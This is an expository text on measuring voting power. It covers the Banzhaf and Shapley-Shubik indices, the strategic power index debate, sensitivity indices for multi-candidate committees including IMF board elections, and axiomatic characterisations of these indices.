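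Napel and Widgrén's formulas are slightly different because they compare each pattern of votes only with the one where the voter votes no, so a voter who already votes no has no power in that pattern. If everyone votes by tossing a fair coin, this gives Penrose's original measure, which is half the Banzhaf index. To get a multiple of the Shapley-Shubik index, they need an unusual distribution in which at least one person always votes yes and the probability of $k$ yes votes is proportional to $1/k$. Kurz and colleagues reverse the voter's vote whether it is yes or no, and the usual distributions then give both classical indices exactly.

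### Why closeness to the ideal outcome is not power

In the EU debate, Garrett and Tsebelis also objected that power indices ignore procedures and strategy. In *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index*, Schmidtchen and Steunenberg (2011) illustrate the problem with a European procedure in which the Commission makes a proposal and each Council member can veto it. With five Council members, the classical indices give the Commission and each member the same share of power, 1/6, although only the Commission chooses what to propose.

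Together with Christian Koboldt, they had responded in 1999 with the strategic power index. It requires a model of the procedure as a game and the game's equilibrium, the outcome when all players pursue their own interests and anticipate what the others will do. Let $\Delta_i$ be the average distance between this outcome and player $i$'s ideal, over many possible ideals and status quos, and let $\Delta_d$ be the same average for a dummy with no say in the decision. The index is

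$$\Psi_i = \frac{\Delta_d - \Delta_i}{\Delta_d}.$$

A player who always gets their ideal scores 1, and a player who does no better than the dummy scores 0.

A player can end up close to the outcome without influencing it. Napel and Widgrén (2002), in *Strategic Power Revisited*, give an example in which three voters choose between −1, 0 and 1 by pairwise majority votes, and the status quo is 0. Voter 1's ideal is always 0. The ideals of voters 2 and 3 are independent and equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. The outcome is 0 unless voters 2 and 3 both want 1 or both want −1, which happens in two of nine cases. The average distance from the outcome is 2/9 for voter 1 and 4/9 for each of the others, so voter 1 scores highest on a measure that rewards closeness to the outcome.

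If voter 1 loses their vote and the status quo wins ties, every outcome stays the same, so voter 1 still scores highest despite having no say. The shadow outcomes do differ. Moving voter 1's ideal from 0 to 1 would change the outcome in four of the nine cases if voter 1 had a vote, and in none otherwise.

The score can also be negative. Suppose one voter always wants the opposite of what all the others want, with ideals uniform on $[0,1]$. The outcome is on average 1/2 away from this voter's ideal, but 1/3 away from the ideal of a dummy whose preferences are unrelated to anyone's, which gives a score of −1/2. A negative score makes sense for success, since the voter does worse than the dummy, but it is hard to see what negative power would be. Nurmi, in *Aspects of Power Overlooked by Power Indices*, also warns that indices based on closeness to a voter's ideal can mislead as badly as the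 classical ones.

Schmidtchen and Steunenberg reply that these examples build in the luck that their index averages out. In the three-voter example, they would let the status quo and all the ideals vary, which gives 81 cases instead of nine. They also cite a theorem by Felsenthal and Machover, which covers yes-no votes where the ideals, the proposal and the status quo are independent draws from a symmetric space. Let $R$ be the average distance from a voter's ideal to the option they like less, and $r$ the average distance to the one they prefer. The voter gets the preferred option with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\beta_i$ and the dummy gets it half the time, so

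$$\Delta_i = \frac{R + r}{2} - \frac{R - r}{2}\,\beta_i, \qquad \Psi_i = \frac{R - r}{R + r}\,\beta_i.$$

The index is then the Banzhaf index times a constant.

But this defence works only when all patterns of votes are equally likely, because averaging does not remove luck under other distributions. The theorem also assumes a random proposal, while the index was meant for procedures in which someone chooses the proposal strategically. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg argue more convincingly that success is often the more useful quantity, for instance in a committee that can only accept or reject proposals from outside. A country deciding whether to join such a committee may care more about getting good outcomes than about causing them.

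### Do preferences belong in a measure of power?

A more radical objection applies to both approaches. In a chapter of *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success* (Braham 2004), Braham and Manfred Holler argue that if power is the ability to affect an outcome, a measure of someone's power must not refer to that person's own preferences. They call this a "core theorem", though they admit it is not a theorem in the formal sense.

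In the main example, A needs the support of either B or C to win. A can offer B almost nothing and threaten to turn to C instead. B accepts because a little is better than nothing, and C would do the same. Napel and Widgrén had concluded that B and C are practically powerless, even though they have swings. Braham and Holler reply that B is able to refuse but unwilling to. They compare B to Robinson Crusoe with a computer on his island, who would rather read *Treasure Island* than watch a Wagner opera. It would be absurd to say that he cannot watch the opera.

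They add that an ability exists whether or not anyone uses it. Salt that never touches water is still soluble, and the US Congress has the power to override a presidential veto even if the president never vetoes anything. Power therefore depends on the options that the rules give a player, not on how the player uses them, and the classical indices meet this condition.

Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, reply that a player's real options depend on what others do, and that others respond to what they think the player wants. They mention Muammar Gaddafi, whose oil money bought him less while other governments distrusted his plans for imported engineering parts and chemicals. When he changed his mind, the US government changed its policy, so his preferences affected what he could do.

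Napel and Widgrén also point out that a measure of power must show how much power a player has, not only whether the player has any. Plutonium and a xenon isotope used in hospital lung scans, for example, are both carcinogenic, but plutonium is far more dangerous. A measure must therefore weight the situations in which the player could make a difference, and they think it reasonable to give no weight to situations that rational players would never reach.

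Napel and Widgrén's last argument is that "cannot" is hard to separate from "will not". Braham and Holler let a phobia remove an option from the game, but not a strong dislike. Yet neither a person with claustrophobia nor one determined to get exercise ever takes the lift, and there are many cases in between. Napel and Widgrén quote David Hume, who felt as safe from an armed enemy who feared the magistrate as from one in chains.

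The argument that other people respond to a person's preferences is the strongest, but it applies mainly to bargaining and agenda setting. In a general election nobody adapts to what one voter wants, and Napel and Widgrén agree that one can leave out the voter's preferences in that case. Braham and Holler continued the exchange in *Power and Preferences Again* (2005).

The two sides disagree less about voting than they appear to. Under the distance-based index, voters score well for wanting what would have happened anyway. A sensitivity index doesn't reward this, because it uses preferences only as something to vary, much as the Banzhaf index involves reversing a vote. With two alternatives, whether a reversal changes the outcome depends only on how the others vote, so the voter's own preferences drop out of the calculation. A sensitivity index therefore satisfies Braham and Holler's requirement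 for yes-no votes.

### Three or more alternatives

Committees often choose among several candidates, and the winner then depends on how they count the votes as well as the weights. Kurz and colleagues consider a hiring committee of three groups with six, five and three members, in which each group votes as a bloc. With two candidates, any two groups have a majority, as in the three-member council, so all three have the same power.

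With $m$ candidates there are $m!$ possible rankings, or six for three candidates. Kurz and colleagues draw a ranking for each voter from some distribution, replace voter $i$'s ranking with one of the others at random, and ask how likely the winner is to change. Even a dictator does not always change the winner in this way, because only a new favourite matters. With three candidates, four of the five possible changes give the dictator a new favourite. In general $m! - (m-1)!$ of the $m! - 1$ changes do. Dividing by the dictator's probability gives

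$$I_i = \sum_P \Pr(P)\, \frac{c_i(P)}{m! - (m-1)!},$$

where $P$ is a list of everyone's rankings and $c_i(P)$ is the number of changes in $i$'s ranking that would alter the winner. A dictator has an index of 1 and a voter who never matters has 0. When $m = 2$, only one change is possible, and the formula gives the probability of being pivotal.

Three of the rules in the comparison are:

- Under plurality, everyone votes for their favourite, and the candidate with the most votes wins.
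- Under the Borda rule with three candidates, each vote is worth two points to the favourite and one to the second choice.
- Under the Copeland rule, the candidates face each other in pairwise majority votes, and the one who beats the most others wins.

Suppose the group of six ranks the candidates bca (b first, then c, then a), the group of five ranks them abc and the group of three ranks them cba. Under the Borda rule, b wins with 20 points, against 12 for c and 10 for a. Four of the five possible changes to the largest group's ranking would produce a different winner, compared with three for the middle group and none for the smallest. Summing these counts over all 216 combinations of rankings gives 588, 516 and 312. Dividing by 864, the total for a dictator, gives indices of 0.681, 0.597 and 0.361.

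Those figures assume an impartial culture, where voters are independent and all rankings are equally likely. The alternative in the table below is the impartial anonymous culture, where every combination of the numbers of voters holding each ranking is equally likely.

| Rule, three candidates | Impartial culture (6, 5, 3) | Impartial anonymous culture (6, 5, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.667, 0.444, 0.444 | 0.571, 0.393, 0.393 |
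| Borda | 0.681, 0.597, 0.361 | 0.616, 0.554, 0.304 |
| Copeland | 0.551, 0.551, 0.551 | 0.473, 0.473, 0.473 |

Copeland treats the groups alike, because any two decide every pairwise vote. Under plurality, the largest group wins whenever the other two disagree, but it makes no difference that one of those two has five votes and the other three. Only the Borda rule distinguishes all three groups, and it comes closest to giving them power in proportion to their size. Kurz and colleagues add up the differences between each group's share of the votes and its share of total power. In the impartial culture, the sum is 2.7 per cent for Borda, 14.3 per cent for plurality and 23.8 per cent for Copeland.

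Power is lower in the impartial anonymous culture than in the impartial culture because voters agree more often. The probability that all three groups have the ranking abc is 1/56 rather than 1/216. Both cultures are cases of an urn model. The urn starts with one ball for each of the six rankings, and each voter in turn draws a ball, returns it, and adds $\alpha$ more balls of the same kind. The model gives the impartial culture when $\alpha = 0$ and the impartial anonymous culture when $\alpha = 1$.

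Under plurality, the largest group's index is the probability that the other two groups have different favourites. After the first of them has drawn a ranking, four of the $6 + \alpha$ balls in the urn carry rankings with a different favourite, so the index is $4/(6+\alpha)$. This equals the table's 2/3 at $\alpha = 0$ and 4/7 at $\alpha = 1$, and it falls towards zero as $\alpha$ grows. The two named cultures are therefore two cases of a family indexed by $\alpha$, as the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices are for yes-no votes.

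### Choosing the head of the IMF

The Executive Board of the International Monetary Fund elects the Fund's Managing Director. Its 24 members have voting weights that depend mostly on the financial contributions of the countries they represent. If there are many nominees, the Board draws up a shortlist of three and then decides "by a majority of the votes cast". The IMF has not specified what this means with three candidates, even when Kurz and colleagues asked. They compared three interpretations: plurality, plurality with a runoff between the top two, and Copeland's rule.

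They also compared the voting weights before and after a reform that began to take effect in 2016 and shifted votes towards emerging economies. With 24 voters there are more than $4.7 \times 10^{18}$ combinations of rankings, so they estimated the indices by simulation. The table gives some of the results for the impartial culture.

| Board member | Plurality, old weights | Plurality, new weights | Runoff, new weights | Copeland, new weights |
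|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.713 | 0.703 | 0.665 | 0.679 |
| Japan | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.223 | 0.216 |
| China | 0.122 | 0.197 | 0.221 | 0.214 |
| Group led by India | 0.090 | 0.099 | 0.115 | 0.109 |

The United States has about 16 per cent of the votes but 70 per cent of a dictator's influence under plurality, because the other votes are spread across many members who rarely unite against it. It has the most influence under plurality and the least with a runoff, while every other member has the most with a runoff and the least under plurality. The choice of method matters more than the reform did for 20 of the 24 members, the exceptions being China, Saudi Arabia, and the Brazilian and Dutch groups. Governments have argued about the weights for years, but the voting method is still not settled.

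Some of these results change when rankings are not assumed to be independent. In the impartial anonymous culture, the influence of the United States under plurality falls by half, to 0.352, and the influence of other members falls by a similar proportion. The method still matters more than the reform for most members, and all except the United States still do best with a runoff. But the United States now does best under Copeland instead of plurality, so a lobbyist in Washington who relied on the impartial culture might push for the wrong rule.

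All these figures assume that members vote according to their true rankings. The Board says it aims to choose the Managing Director by consensus, so the figures describe the members' positions if consensus fails.

### A second freedom: which changes count

The index needs a way of counting preference changes as well as a distribution over preferences. In a yes-no vote, a voter can change in only one way. With three candidates there are five possible changes, of which only some may alter the winner. Kurz and colleagues measure the share of changes that alter the winner, but they mention two alternatives: checking whether at least one change would alter the winner, or counting how many other candidates the voter could make win.

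These measures can disagree even when the rule and the distribution are the same, as in the hiring committee under plurality with three candidates and an impartial culture.

If the other two groups share a favourite, that favourite wins with eight votes and the group of six has no influence. The other two groups disagree with probability 2/3, and the group of six then decides alone, like a dictator. Its index is therefore 2/3 on all three measures.

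The group of five has no influence if the groups of six and three agree. Suppose instead that they disagree, with the six for a and the three for b. If the group of five votes for b, then b wins with eight votes. If it votes for a or c, then a wins. The group can therefore choose between a and b but cannot elect c. The three measures treat this situation differently:

- **Share of changes.** If the group's favourite is b, which has probability 1/3, every change of favourite makes a the winner, and the group scores 1. If its favourite is a or c, only the two rankings with b on top alter the winner, out of the four that would do so for a dictator, and the group scores 1/2. The average is $\tfrac13 + \tfrac23 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac23$.
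- **Any change.** Some change always alters the winner, so the group scores 1.
- **Other outcomes within reach.** The group can bring about one other outcome, while a dictator could bring about two, so it scores 1/2.

Multiplying by 2/3, the probability that the groups of six and three disagree, gives indices of 4/9, 2/3 and 1/3. The group of three is in the same position as the group of five, because any two of the groups of six, five and three form a majority.

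The gap widens with the number of candidates. The same reasoning for $m$ candidates gives the following indices.

| Measure | Group of six | Groups of five and three | The same with ten candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of changes | $(m-1)/m$ | $2(m-1)/m^2$ | 0.9 and 0.18 |
| Any change | $(m-1)/m$ | $(m-1)/m$ | 0.9 and 0.9 |
| Other outcomes within reach | $(m-1)/m$ | $1/m$ | 0.9 and 0.1 |

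With two candidates, every entry is 1/2, which is the Banzhaf index. With very many candidates, the smaller groups have almost no power on two of the measures and almost as much power as a dictator on the third.

Each measure suits a different purpose. A lobbyist who can persuade a group to adopt any ranking needs to know whether some change would alter the winner. The share of changes that alter the winner suits unplanned shifts of opinion, on the further assumption that all new rankings are equally likely. The number of outcomes within reach is closer to the idea of power as a range of options. Kurz and colleagues accept that there is more than one reasonable measure and quote the game theorist Robert Aumann's comparison of solution concepts to different maps of the same territory. They also prove that, in the impartial culture, their index is the only one with two properties adapted from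 the Banzhaf index, but one of these properties already fixes the total by counting every change that alters the winner.

Braham and Holler's requirement distinguishes between the measures. Whether a voter can alter the winner by changing their ranking, and how many outcomes they can bring about, depend only on the other voters' rankings. The share of changes that alter the winner also depends on the voter's own ranking. For example, the group of five scores 1 when b is its favourite and 1/2 otherwise. Anyone who thinks a voter's power should not depend on their own preferences therefore has a reason to reject the index that Kurz and colleagues chose, although it is as good as the others for yes-no votes.

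## Characterisations beyond yes-no voting

The classical uniqueness proofs break every voting rule into unanimity games and use the transfer axiom to combine the results. Recent work on yes-no rules still uses this decomposition. Abe (2026), in *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games*, starts from the Security Council, where a permanent member has about 100 times the power of a non-permanent member on the Shapley-Shubik index but only 2.5 times on the Deegan-Packel index. Abe derives a single measure of concentration, proportional to the sum of the squared Deegan-Packel indices. Its main axiom averages over the unanimity games that make up a rule.

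In a yes-no vote, the join of two rules takes the larger of their outcomes, with passing counted as larger than failing. Committees that choose among several candidates have no equivalent operation, because if one rule elects a and another elects b, neither outcome is larger.

The alphabetically later of two candidates could be treated as the larger outcome, but then the combined rule depends on the candidates' names, and the sensitivity index violates transfer. Suppose one rule elects voter 1's favourite of a, b and c, and another elects voter 1's least favourite. Voter 1 has an index of 1 under both. The join elects whichever of these two candidates comes later in the alphabet, which is c for four of voter 1's six possible rankings and b for the other two, so voter 1's index is 2/3. It is also 2/3 under the meet. The indices under the join and meet therefore sum to 4/3, while those under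 the original rules sum to 2, and transfer requires the sums to be equal.

Kurz and colleagues point out that even in yes-no voting, the usual proof does not work for a theorem about weighted rules alone, because the join of two weighted rules may not be weighted. For example, the unanimity games on AB and on CD are both weighted, but their join, like the earlier rule with three pairs, is not.

### Several levels of approval

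Joins and meets of voting rules are still defined if the options are ordered. A voter may have three ordered levels (no, abstain and yes), and the committee's decision can have several levels too. In such a rule, the outcome is lowest if everyone chooses the lowest level and highest if everyone chooses the highest, and a voter who moves up a level never lowers the outcome. Dubey's axioms (symmetry, null player, transfer and a total of 1) can be stated for these rules, but they no longer determine a unique index.

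The usual extension of the Shapley-Shubik index is based on a hypothetical roll call in which voters announce their levels of approval one by one in random order, with all levels equally likely. A voter's index is the expected share of the range of outcomes that their announcement rules out.

Suppose a proposal passes if B votes yes and A does not vote no. If A votes first, A decides the outcome by voting no, which has probability 1/3. If B votes first, A decides the outcome only if B has voted yes, which also has probability 1/3. A's index is therefore 1/3, and B's is 2/3.

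Dubey's axioms do not require the levels to be equally likely. *Axiomatizations for the Shapley-Shubik power index* gives a family of alternative indices in which all voters announce the same fixed level. If everyone always abstains, B decides every time, so A gets 0 and B gets 1. This index is still symmetric, gives null voters zero and satisfies transfer, and its values sum to 1.

Any exchangeable distribution of levels gives an index with these properties. A decides when A speaks first and votes no, or when B speaks first and votes yes. If a voter abstains with probability $q$, A's power is therefore $(1-q)/2$, which can be anything from 0 to 1/2.

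If nobody can abstain, A's power is 1/2 however likely a yes vote is. Hu proved in 2006 that, more generally, the roll call gives the Shapley-Shubik index for yes-no rules under every exchangeable distribution of votes. When voters have a third option, such as abstaining, the choice of distribution matters, even though their powers still add up to 1.

Dubey's axioms do not always suffice when there are only two outcomes, as the example with A and B shows. *An Axiomatization of the Shapley-Shubik Index for Interval Decisions* cites a 2005 theorem by Josep Freixas according to which they always do, however many levels voters have. Touyem (2021), in *On Continuous Simple Games*, devotes an appendix to an error in the count of pivotal voters in Freixas's article.

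### Average convexity

An axiom called average convexity restores uniqueness. It uses the average game of a rule, which assigns each coalition a strength. This strength is the average change in the outcome when all the coalition's members switch from the lowest level to the highest, as a fraction of the full range of outcomes. The average gives equal weight to every combination of the other voters' levels.

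In the example, A makes a difference only if B votes yes, so A's strength is 1/3. B makes a difference unless A votes no, so B's strength is 2/3. These sum to 1. The extended index is always the Shapley value of the average game.

For yes-no rules, a single voter's strength in the average game is their Banzhaf index, and the game's Shapley value is the Shapley-Shubik index. In the majority council, each member alone has a strength of 1/2 and each pair has a strength of 1, so every member's Shapley value is 1/3.

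Average convexity requires that if two mixtures of average games are equal, mixing the corresponding rules' indices in the same proportions also gives equal results. The average game in the example is a mixture of the average games of two rules, with weight 1/3 on the rule where only A's yes matters and 2/3 on the rule where only B's yes matters. A has a power of 1 under the first rule and 0 under the second, so the axiom gives A an index of 1/3. The index based on universal abstention violates the axiom because it gives A zero.

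Average convexity, a total of 1, equal treatment and the null player axiom together determine the index. The proof begins with the rules under which a proposal succeeds only if every member of a set $T$ chooses the highest level. For these rules, the last three axioms are enough to determine the index, because the members of $T$ share the total equally. The average game of any other rule is a sum of positive and negative multiples of their average games. Moving the negative terms to the other side and rescaling gives an equation between two mixtures, in which the index of the new rule is the only unknown.

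The weight of 1/3 on A's rule is the probability that B votes yes when all three levels are equally likely, so the axiom already assumes the uniform distribution. If one computes the average game with other probabilities, keeping voters independent and identically distributed, the same proof singles out a different index, provided the probability of the highest level is not exactly 1/2. Average convexity is a reasonable way to extend an index from simple rules to complicated ones, but it cannot justify preferring the uniform distribution.

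### Positions on a continuous scale

Some committees set a number, such as a tax rate. Each voter's position and the outcome are numbers between 0 and 1. The roll call extends to these rules if positions are drawn independently from a uniform distribution. Sascha Kurz conjectured in 2014 that Dubey's axioms uniquely determine the resulting index. *An Axiomatization of the Shapley-Shubik Index for Interval Decisions* disproves this using other symmetric distributions of positions.

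Its example has two voters with positions $x_1$ and $x_2$ and the outcome $x_1x_2^2$. If $x$ is the position of a typical voter, the power of voter 1 works out as

$$\tfrac12\big(1 - E[x(1-x)]\big).$$

This is 5/12 for uniform positions and 3/8 if everyone always chooses 1/2. It approaches 1/2 as positions move to the ends of the scale. When the outcome is a weighted average of the positions, each voter's power equals their weight under all these distributions.

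Average convexity also works here, but the same article uses a different axiom, called homogeneous increments sharing. It resembles the version of transfer that deletes one winning coalition. Suppose a change in the rule increases the strength of one coalition $S$ by $\varepsilon$ whenever the positions of the players outside $S$ fall in a certain box, and changes no other coalition's strength. Each member of $S$ must then gain, and each outsider must lose, an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$ times the volume of the box, with factors of proportionality that can depend only on $S$.

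With at least three voters, this axiom, the null player axiom, a condition on limits and the requirement that the voters' power sums to 1 determine the index for all rules that step functions can approximate closely. Together they imply symmetry. This axiom uses the volume of the box, which is the probability that uniformly distributed positions fall inside it. Replacing the volume with the probability under another symmetric distribution gives a modified axiom, which the index based on that distribution satisfies instead.

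The index also depends only on the outcomes when at least one voter is at 0 or 1, which its inventors admit is open to criticism. The rules $x_1x_2^2$ and $\min\{x_1, x_2^2\}$ agree in all such cases, so they have the same index. Yet if voter 1 is at 0.3 and voter 2 at 0.9, a small move by voter 2 changes the outcome only under the product rule.

A sensitivity index based on small changes has the same property if positions are independent and uniform, because the effects of voter $i$'s small moves, averaged over the whole scale, add up to the difference between the outcomes with $i$ at 1 and with $i$ at 0. Under both rules, this average is 1/3 for voter 1 and 1/2 for voter 2. With any other smooth distribution, the index generally also depends on the outcomes at intermediate positions.

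### Coalitions under plurality

When votes are split among several candidates, whether a group wins can depend on how its opponents organise. *Power in plurality games* (van den Brink, Dimitrov and Rusinowska, 2024) studies rules that specify which coalitions win in each partition of the voters. At least one coalition must win in each partition, and a winning coalition must keep winning if it grows or if its opponents split up.

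Their index gives every partition the same weight, divides that weight equally among the winning coalitions, and divides each coalition's share equally among its members. In the hiring committee example, groups A, B and C have six, five and three votes, and the coalition with the most votes wins.

| Partition | Winner | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C separate | A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AB against C | AB | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
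| AC against B | AC | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| BC against A | BC | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All together | ABC | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average | | 7/15 | 4/15 | 4/15 |

The axioms describe what happens when one more coalition $S$ becomes a winner in one partition, which already has $k$ winners:

- Members of the same winning coalition gain or lose equally.
- All existing winning coalitions change by the same total.
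- The power of voters in losing coalitions stays the same.
- The gap between the change for $S$ and the change for an existing winner, added up over all existing winners, is $1/|P|$, where $|P|$ is the number of partitions.

A further axiom gives everyone equal power if every coalition wins in every partition. Power always adds up to 1 by definition.

These conditions leave no freedom. Let $s$ be the change for $S$ and $t$ the change for each existing winner. Then $s + kt = 0$ and $k(s - t) = 1/|P|$, so

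$$s = \frac{1}{|P|(k+1)}, \qquad t = -\frac{1}{|P|\,k(k+1)}.$$

Van den Brink and colleagues prove that adding winning coalitions one at a time can turn any of their voting rules into the one where every coalition wins. Working backwards through these steps gives the index for every rule.

The number $1/|P|$ weights every partition equally. Suppose each group in the hiring committee independently picks one of three candidates with equal probability, and groups form a coalition when they pick the same candidate. The partition with all groups together then has probability 1/9, and each of the others has probability 2/9. If the axiom uses these probabilities as weights, the same algebra gives A a power of 13/27 instead of 7/15.

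The index also measures something closer to a share of the payoff than to influence. Each winning coalition divides its part equally among all its members, so every voter gets a positive value, even one with no votes, which violates the null player axiom.

### A potential for committees with several candidates

For committees that choose among unordered candidates, Kurz and colleagues use a potential, a function $Q$ that gives each voting rule one number so that a voter's power is the drop in this number when the voter leaves. This method needs no joins or meets, and Dragan (1996) and Ortmann (1998) had used it earlier for the Banzhaf index.

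In a yes-no vote, a player who leaves is treated as always voting no. For the Banzhaf index, $Q$ is the number of winning coalitions divided by $2^{n-1}$. The majority council has four winning coalitions, so $Q = 1$. Without C, only AB wins, and $Q = 1/2$. C's power is the difference between the two values, 1/2.

A voter who ranks $m$ candidates has no such neutral way to leave. Kurz and colleagues therefore fix the voter's ranking at each of the $m!$ possibilities in turn. Let $\Gamma$ be a committee, and let $\Gamma^{-i}_\pi$ be the smaller committee that remains when voter $i$'s ranking is always $\pi$. An index $\psi$ admits an average potential if there is a function $Q$ such that, for every committee and voter,

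$$\psi_i(\Gamma) = Q(\Gamma) - \frac{1}{m!}\sum_{\pi} Q\big(\Gamma^{-i}_\pi\big).$$

Their impartial culture index has this property, and its potential is the total power of all voters. In the hiring committee with plurality rule and three candidates, the groups of six, five and three have indices of 2/3, 4/9 and 4/9, which add up to 14/9. If the group of six always favours a, the other two groups can elect someone else only by agreeing on that candidate, and each then has an index of 4/9.

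| Group with a fixed ranking | Total power of the other two | Drop from 14/9 |
|---|---|---|
| Six | 8/9 | 2/3 |
| Five | 10/9 | 4/9 |
| Three | 10/9 | 4/9 |

This works because the other voters' power is an equally weighted average over voter $i$'s possible rankings. Fixing $i$'s ranking and averaging over the rankings afterwards therefore gives the same number. Subtracting that number from the total leaves only $i$'s own power.

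In the hiring committee, the averaging was unnecessary because the rule treats all candidates alike, so the other members' total power is the same whichever ranking is fixed. Averaging matters for the yes-no rule under which a proposal passes if A and at least one of B and C vote yes. The Banzhaf indices of A, B and C are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, with a total of 5/4. If A always votes yes, B and C have a total power of 1, and if A always votes no, they have none. The average is 1/2, so the total falls by 3/4, which is A's index.

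### The induction

The theorem also needs a condition on the total. A swing for voter $i$ is now a pair consisting of a list of everyone's rankings and a different ranking for $i$ that would change the winner. Let $\chi_i(\Gamma)$ be the number of such pairs. An index distributes the swings if

$$\sum_i \psi_i(\Gamma) = X(\Gamma), \qquad X(\Gamma) = \frac{\sum_i \chi_i(\Gamma)}{(m!)^n\,(m!-1)}.$$

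This total is for the version of the index that is a plain probability. The version that assigns a dictator the value 1 multiplies $X$ by a constant (5/4 for three candidates), and the rest of the argument stays the same.

Kurz and colleagues prove that their index is the only one that admits an average potential and distributes the swings. Suppose $\psi$ is any index with both properties. Adding up the equation for the potential over all $n$ voters gives $X(\Gamma)$ on the left. Solving for $Q(\Gamma)$ gives

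$$Q(\Gamma) = \frac1n\left[X(\Gamma) + \frac{1}{m!}\sum_i\sum_\pi Q\big(\Gamma^{-i}_\pi\big)\right].$$

All the committees on the right have one voter fewer. One can set $Q$ to zero for committees without voters without affecting any voter's power. The formula then determines $Q$ for committees with one voter, then two, and so on. Since $Q$ determines $\psi$, there is only one such index.

For the rule where A needs B or C, the steps are:

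1. With one voter, $Q = 1$ if that voter decides the outcome and $Q = 0$ if the outcome never changes.
2. With two voters, $X = 1$ if both must agree, if either is enough, or if one of them decides alone. In each case the smaller committees contribute $\tfrac12 \times 2 = 1$, so $Q = \tfrac12(1+1) = 1$.
3. With all three voters, $X = 5/4$. Fixing A's vote gives committees with $Q = 1$ and $Q = 0$, and fixing B's or C's vote always gives $Q = 1$. So $Q = \tfrac13\big(\tfrac54 + \tfrac52\big) = \tfrac54$.

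A's power is then $\tfrac54 - \tfrac12 = \tfrac34$, and B and C each have $\tfrac54 - 1 = \tfrac14$.

The theorem does not assume symmetry, positivity or the null player axiom, but the index has all these properties. However, both conditions must hold for every function from rankings to winners. Fixing a ranking in an ordinary weighted committee can produce one that is biased towards a candidate or whose winner never changes. Anyone interested only in ordinary committees has to accept the conditions for these cases too.

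The induction would work for any other total. If the total is 1 when the outcome can change and 0 when it cannot, $Q$ for three voters in the example becomes $\tfrac13\big(1 + \tfrac52\big) = \tfrac76$. The powers are then the Shapley-Shubik indices, 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C.

The same happens for every yes-no rule. The Shapley-Shubik index is the Shapley value of the average game, which has its own potential, and the average game also gives equal weight to each voter's possible votes. Both classical indices therefore have an average potential, and only the total distinguishes them. The theorem's condition on the total is as close to circular as the total swings axiom is for the Banzhaf index.

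### Where impartial culture enters

The preference distribution enters the theorem in two places. The weight $1/m!$ on each ranking in the average potential treats all of a voter's rankings as equally likely, whatever the other voters' rankings are. The factor $(m!)^n$ in the total gives every list of rankings the same weight. Only the second assumption implies impartial culture by itself, since the first is also compatible with the Shapley-Shubik index in yes-no votes. The remaining factor, $m!-1$, reflects the separate decision to treat all changes of a voter's ranking as equally likely.

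For the impartial anonymous culture, Kurz and colleagues prove only that their index equals the Shapley-Shubik index when there are two candidates, and they give no characterisation of it for three or more. The proof for impartial culture does not carry over directly, because one voter's ranking is now evidence about the others' rankings, and total power can no longer serve as the potential. For example, when three voters decide by unanimity, total power is 1, and fixing one voter's vote reduces it to 1/2 on average. The drop is therefore 1/2, but each voter's index is 1/3.

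## Characterising a sensitivity index for every distribution

Kurz and colleagues define their sensitivity index for any distribution of rankings, but characterise it only under impartial culture. To state what is missing, let $R$ be a list of everyone's rankings, $\rho$ a rule that picks a winner for each list, $P$ a distribution over lists, and $d_i(\rho, R)$ the difference that voter $i$ makes at $R$. In a yes-no vote, $d_i$ is 1 if $i$ is pivotal and 0 otherwise. A sensitivity index is the average

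$$\mu_i(\rho, P) = \sum_R P(R)\, d_i(\rho, R),$$

and the open problem is to find axioms that only this index satisfies, without fixing $P$ beforehand.

Nobody seems to have posed the problem in this form. Kurz and colleagues leave more general probability assumptions to future research but do not ask for a characterisation. Napel and Widgrén remark that axioms clarify the measuring tool but not what is being measured, and they leave open which measure of ex post power to average. *Mostly Sunny*, a 2014 forecast of power index research by Kurz and colleagues, covers computation and the design of rules with a given distribution of power, but not this problem. As of December 2026 there are several partial answers but no published solution.

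The problem is also ambiguous. One could look for axioms that describe the whole family of indices that arise as $P$ varies, axioms that single out one member of the family without mentioning probability, or axioms on $\mu$ as a function of both the rule and the distribution.

### The whole family

For yes-no votes, the family can be described without probabilities. The argument is original, although it just takes a criterion that de Finetti used for betting odds and applies it to voting.

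Coherence is a condition on every finite list of claims of the form "voter $i$ is pivotal under rule $v$", where each claim has a positive or negative weight. If the weights of the true claims add up to at most $c$ for every pattern of votes, then the corresponding index values, multiplied by the same weights, must also add up to at most $c$.

For example, at most two members of the three-member council can be pivotal at once, so a coherent index gives its members a total of at most 2. This excludes the index that satisfies the four shared axioms for three voters but gives every council member a power of 1. Coherence also implies transfer, because in every pattern of votes a voter is pivotal under as many of the two rules $v$ and $w$ as of $v \vee w$ and $v \wedge w$.

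An index for a fixed set of voters is coherent exactly when it gives the probabilities of being pivotal under some distribution. Any index that gives such probabilities is coherent, because an average cannot exceed the largest value it averages. For the converse, there are finitely many rules, so each of the $2^n$ patterns of votes gives a finite list with one entry for each voter and rule. The entry is one if the voter is pivotal and zero otherwise. The index is a list of the same length. If it is not a weighted average of the $2^n$ lists, some hyperplane separates it from all of them, and the hyperplane's coefficients are weights that violate coherence.

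Coherence is hard to judge as an axiom because it combines infinitely many inequalities that have little appeal individually. It does, however, show exactly what the family requires.

However, the index does not always determine the distribution. Suppose three voters always cast an even number of yes votes, and the four such voting patterns are equally likely. Any two votes are then independent and equally likely to be yes or no, so the index equals the Banzhaf index for every voter under every rule, even though the other two votes always determine the third.

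### One index and no distribution

Many sets of axioms that do not involve probability characterise the classical indices for yes-no votes. Haake and Schneider (2026) add another for the Banzhaf index in *An Axiomatization of the Banzhaf Index to Measure Influence*. Their axioms come from qualitative comparative analysis, a method social scientists use to find which combinations of conditions go with an outcome.

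Such theorems do avoid choosing a distribution first, but their axioms then imply one.

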